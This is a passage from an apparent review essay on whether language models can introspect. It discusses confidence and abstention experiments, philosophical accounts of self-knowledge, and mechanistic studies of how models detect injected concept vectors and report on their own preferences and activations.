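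The most useful control used invented facts. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, and it then answered about half of the full set correctly. They next trained its self-judgment only on ordinary trivia, and its sensitivity on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

This is probably the best published control for environmental cues in a test of this kind, because how obscure a fictional event sounds is a poor guide to whether this model has learned it. It resembles Hampton's trials without a sample, in which the experimenter controlled what the monkey could know. Some fictional questions may still be easier to guess than others. To check, the researchers could give the same self-judgment training to a copy that never learned the fictional facts and measure how well it predicts the first model's successes. The model might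 also be recognising questions it has seen before, which would be a private cue but not a check on whether it can recall the answer.

### Using confidence without representing it

A model can use its confidence without representing it as its own confidence. If it delegates only because every answer has weak support, it doesn't have to represent the answers as its own or as likely to be wrong. The abstention prompt that Kumaran's team used told models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct option, which is an instruction about the options.

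In a harder task, the same researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but when it was 80% confident, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. It should have answered at any threshold below 80%. The model may have been comparing its confidence with the threshold, but the same pattern could appear if a higher number in the prompt simply made it more likely to abstain.

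Kumaran and colleagues' best evidence for a second-order process is that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models they analysed, even after accounting for the probability of the answer. The models gave these ratings in a separate run, where the prompt included their own answer for them to evaluate. The researchers say this is consistent with a second-order process but doesn't prove one. A first-order process could also rate an answer that appears in the prompt, much as it would rate someone else's. Singh and colleagues point out that first-order and second-order processes can produce identical reports, and the same is true of choices.

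To represent confidence as its own, a model must also keep track of whose knowledge is in question. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested this in a team game. When asked directly, models that didn't reason in writing were right 95.0% of the time about what a teammate knew, but only 61.5% of the time about what they knew themselves. Misunderstanding questions about knowledge therefore can't fully explain their lower accuracy about themselves.

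## Does the mechanism represent the model's own state?

First-order and second-order processes can lead to the same reports and choices, so some researchers study the mechanism that produces a report. Singh and colleagues require both a second-order process and privileged access. Dependence on a model's activations is not enough, since even labelling a film review depends on them.

They explain this requirement by comparing models with computer programs. An ordinary program stores a customer's balance, say, and subtracts from it. A reflective program can also obtain a description of what it has stored, for instance that it holds a number called "balance", and act on that description. Each layer of a transformer uses the activations from the layer below, as the ordinary program uses the balance. To meet the requirement, some part of the model must also represent those activations as its own,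 as a guess, or as something that doesn't belong there.

A rule that prints "my activations were altered" when the activations get too large could be very accurate without representing the model's own state. Singh's team borrows an argument from William Ramsey's work on representation. A two-metal strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of temperature adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Similarly, a feature that makes a model say its activations were altered may be only a link in the causal chain between the alteration and the report.

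Singh and colleagues suggest three findings that would be better, though not conclusive, evidence that a state represents "my processing is abnormal." The state should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Other processes should use it, for example to make the model hedge. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from its trigger, by finding cases where the activations are large but nobody has altered them, and cases where someone has altered them without making them large.

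Psychologists have had a similar disagreement about children and animals, which Josef Perner calls the state/content problem. In *Metacognition of Ignorance*, Perner (2011) asks whether an animal that declines a test has a mental state with the content "I am ignorant", or whether being ignorant is enough to make it decline. Perner and Dienes (2012) illustrate the difference in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?* To predict whether you will come to a meeting, I have to know whether you know about it, but to predict whether I will come, I only have to know about it myself. Likewise, a chimpanzee that doesn't know which tube holds the food may look inside simply because it doesn't know, and being aware of its ignorance wouldn't help.

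### Whether self-knowledge needs an inner monitor

Singh and colleagues' argument concerns one picture of introspection, in which a dedicated capacity inspects the mind's other states. Some theories of human self-knowledge don't involve such a capacity, including transparency theories and the inferential kind that Carruthers defends. According to transparency theories, we learn about our beliefs by thinking about the world. For example, to find out whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining. The philosopher Alex Byrne states this as a rule: if p, believe that you believe p.

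The rule doesn't explain how you know that you have no opinion, since you can't learn that from any fact about the weather. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, suggests another rule for such cases: if a question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer. This would make the animal experiments relevant to self-knowledge even if Perner is right that the animals may only be judging the test to be hard, much as a person judges a room to be hot. However, the animal has to judge the difficulty from its own attempt at the test. Similarly, a language model would be using a private cue if its report depended on how hard it found the question to answer, but not if it depended on how obscure the question looked.

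The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) goes further, holding that animals can have metacognition without any concept of knowledge or of mental states. Critics reply that a looser definition is too broad. Perner and Dienes point out that when you reach for something, your brain predicts where your hand should be and corrects any error. If monitoring and correcting another process were enough for metacognition, almost all behaviour would be metacognitive. Language models might qualify just as easily, because when researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate.

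Ferrara proposes a minimal requirement for language models. In first-order leakage, a change to the activations pushes the model directly towards certain words. In second-order access, one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another, so that the report represents the change. A learned association can be enough for access, so a learned detector might pass Ferrara's test and fail Singh's. To estimate how much of a model's success is leakage, Ferrara compares

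leakage share = 1 − m₀ / m

where m is how much more often the model reports a change on altered trials than on unaltered ones, and m₀ is the same difference as the effect on the model's output approaches zero. If m is 40 percentage points and m₀ is 10, leakage accounts for 75%. Ferrara's own models detected nothing, so they had no success to divide up.

For many practical purposes, such as checking whether someone has tampered with a model, a reliable detector may be enough, whether or not it represents the model's own state. But a developer still needs to understand the mechanism to know when it will fail. A detector that responds to the size of the activations, for example, would miss small changes and give false alarms when the activations were large for ordinary reasons.

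### How Gemma detects an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injected concept to the answer "yes". It examines the model's layers using transcoders, separately trained approximations that break a layer's computation into simpler units called features.

Without an injection, some features, which the researchers call gates, push Gemma towards "no". An injection makes them less active. The most important gate responds this way to both a concept vector and its reverse, which would explain why either can lead Gemma to report a thought. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal levels but left the injection in place, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' altered levels into runs without an injection, Gemma falsely reported injected thoughts up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the features that pushed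 hardest towards "yes" made no meaningful difference, which is further evidence that the injection doesn't simply push Gemma towards "yes".

The signal that suppresses the gates comes from hundreds of thousands of features, mostly in the layers soon after the injection. One feature for geological terms responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections. Each feature contributes very little, but removing all of them roughly doubled the main gate's activity after an injection. Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the model. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels and began Gemma's reply with a claim of detection, it still named the concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset.

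The gates respond much more weakly in the version of Gemma without post-training. To find out which part of post-training matters, the researchers took OLMo-3.1-32B before its preference training and trained it in different ways:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Better replies only | −13.5 points |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | +14.4 points |
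| The same kind of training with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |

The model therefore seems to need the contrast between better and worse replies, not just good examples. The effect remained whichever subject area the researchers left out of the training data, so OLMo probably didn't learn to detect injections from examples about injections. Researchers don't yet know why this training produces a detector.

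Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate. It also raised the share of trials on which Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept, from 4.6% to 24.1%. The main gate still worked the same way, so the gate isn't just a reluctance to discuss inner states. The researchers also trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations on every trial. On concepts they hadn't used in training, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. The vector was the same on every trial, so it couldn't have indicated which trials were altered. It must have helped Gemma use information the model already had.

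A learned detector with many inputs and a strong bias towards reporting nothing could still explain all of this. The best sign of something more abstract is that very different concepts suppress the same gates, since Singh's team would expect a representation of abnormality to generalise across concepts. But many gates are also active around negative answers in ordinary text, so they may represent only that the answer is "no".

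One test would be to check whether an injection also reduces the gates' activity when Gemma answers unrelated questions, and whether a misleading prompt reduces it without an injection. Evidence of a second-order process would be stronger if the gates, or a signal that feeds them, tracked alterations specifically and Gemma used that signal to become more cautious in other answers. The researchers say that genuine introspection is hard to distinguish from simulated introspection, and that the distinction is hard to define.

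### Separate mechanisms for whether and where

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* examines attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In its locating task, the models chose among ten numbered words or answered "none". With the labels in their usual order from 0 to 9, the results were:

| Model | Located a concept vector | Located a random vector | Said "none" when nothing had changed |
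|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 0.8% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 6.7% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 0% | 93% |

In each model, the researchers found a set of 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of its heads, that affected whether it reported a change. An injection makes these heads promote a report, whereas it makes the gate features in the larger Gemma stop suppressing one. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position the model reported. The researchers showed this by combining the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run on only 3% to 5%.

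Supplying the router heads' information didn't fully restore the reports when the gate heads had their normal outputs. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that the model meets Lindsey's requirement of a metacognitive representation, because it doesn't translate the altered state directly into an answer. This does distinguish the reports from a stimulated model's completion of "I am thinking about" with "love". But having separate mechanisms for detection and identification doesn't establish metacognition, since a fire panel can also have one circuit that controls whether the alarm sounds and another that shows which room the smoke is in.

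The model may also have to do very little to obtain the information about position. The trace that Rubin and colleagues found in untrained networks was still present 256 tokens after the list of sentences. At that point, a probe identified the altered sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with about 11% without an injection. The router heads may only have to read such a trace.

The random vectors in the table were as long as the concept vectors, so these models weren't following Singh's rule about the size of the activations. Concepts that the models located well also changed what the gate heads read only slightly more than concepts they located badly. In Qwen, the main change was 1.22 times as large, but the heads read it 1.80 times as strongly because it better matched the pattern they detect. The researchers conclude that the models respond to the content of the injection rather than to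 any large disturbance.

That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best and made no such selection among the random vectors. Other models do notice random disturbances. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their activations had been disturbed. Without any disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest random noise, most said "yes" at least 95.9% of the time. In Rubin's experiment, half of the injections were random vectors, and OLMo 3 32B correctly located 89.6% of all injections. Even if it located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones.

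A mechanism that responds more strongly to certain directions would still be a detector. It would be more useful to know whether the same heads respond to other disturbances, and whether they affect what a model says when nobody has asked about injections. The researchers leave both questions for later work.

### Shared computation between a decision and a report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for introspection in the overlap between how a model makes a decision and how it describes that decision. They count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and comes from the process it describes. They use the task from Plunkett's earlier experiment, in which a model learns to choose for fictional characters and then reports the preferences behind its choices.

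The researchers trained Qwen3-32B only on choices, yet it eventually learned to describe them. After 1,000 steps of training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The information about preferences had also moved five or six layers earlier, perhaps to where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could use it. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B described its preferences better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

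The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same character. One model in each pair started from the later version of Qwen and described itself accurately, while the other started from the earlier version and did not. Both chose well. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to its decisions (a vector d) and to its reports (a vector r), and calculated

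similarity = (d · r) / (‖d‖ ‖r‖)

which is 1 if both tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. To check these estimates, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

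This is useful evidence against the idea that a report comes from a separately stored self-description. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't yet classify individual models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe. In the main comparison, all the accurate models also started from the version with more training, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect that training rather than the accuracy of the reports.

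Shared computation doesn't require a second-order process either. A model might learn that Prometheus likes quiet hotels, then use that fact both to choose a hotel for him and to describe the choice. A transparency theory would predict this. Singh and colleagues look for a second-order process that researchers can separate from the first-order one, as a magnetic pulse separated monkeys' confidence from their answers.

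The two proposals are compatible if the report and the decision draw on the same state, but reporting also requires a separate process to read that state. To show this, researchers would have to find parts of the model that take the shared preference as input and are needed for reports but not for decisions. Disabling those parts should impair the model's reports about its own choices more than its descriptions of someone else's. If it doesn't, the parts might be needed for describing preferences of any kind.

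### Whether the same mechanism reads ordinary states

Researchers found the circuits for detecting injections by planting states in models, so those circuits might play no part in reports on ordinary states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, compared the two cases directly. They trained small models to report particular quantities inside themselves, such as the activation of one neuron. They then tested the reports on natural values and on values that they had overwritten while the model was running:

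| Reports follow natural values | Reports follow overwritten values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model uses something correlated with the value |
| No | Yes | The model detects anomalies but doesn't read the natural value |
| Yes | Yes | The model reads the value itself |

With ordinary training on correct answers, Llama-3.2-1B reported natural values well, but its reports often failed to follow overwritten ones. For neurons in late layers, its reports were no better than chance unless the activation came from the last token before the question. The model had learned to predict the neuron's activation from other information, which Tang's team calls causal bypass. When the team included overwritten values in the training, the reports followed both kinds of value much better and generalized better to unfamiliar text.

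These models therefore learned to read the right quantity, but the attention heads that carried natural values only partly overlapped with those that carried overwritten ones. Some heads seemed to attend to the relevant token only when the researchers had intervened. This is a reason for caution about the circuits in Gemma and the smaller models, since a mechanism that detects injections may not be the one that reads an ordinary state.

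The trained models could report a neuron's activation at new positions in the text, but not the activations of neurons or layers they hadn't been trained on. They seem to have learned routes from particular places in the network to the answer, rather than a general ability to represent their own activations. Tang and colleagues say they are aiming only at first-order awareness.
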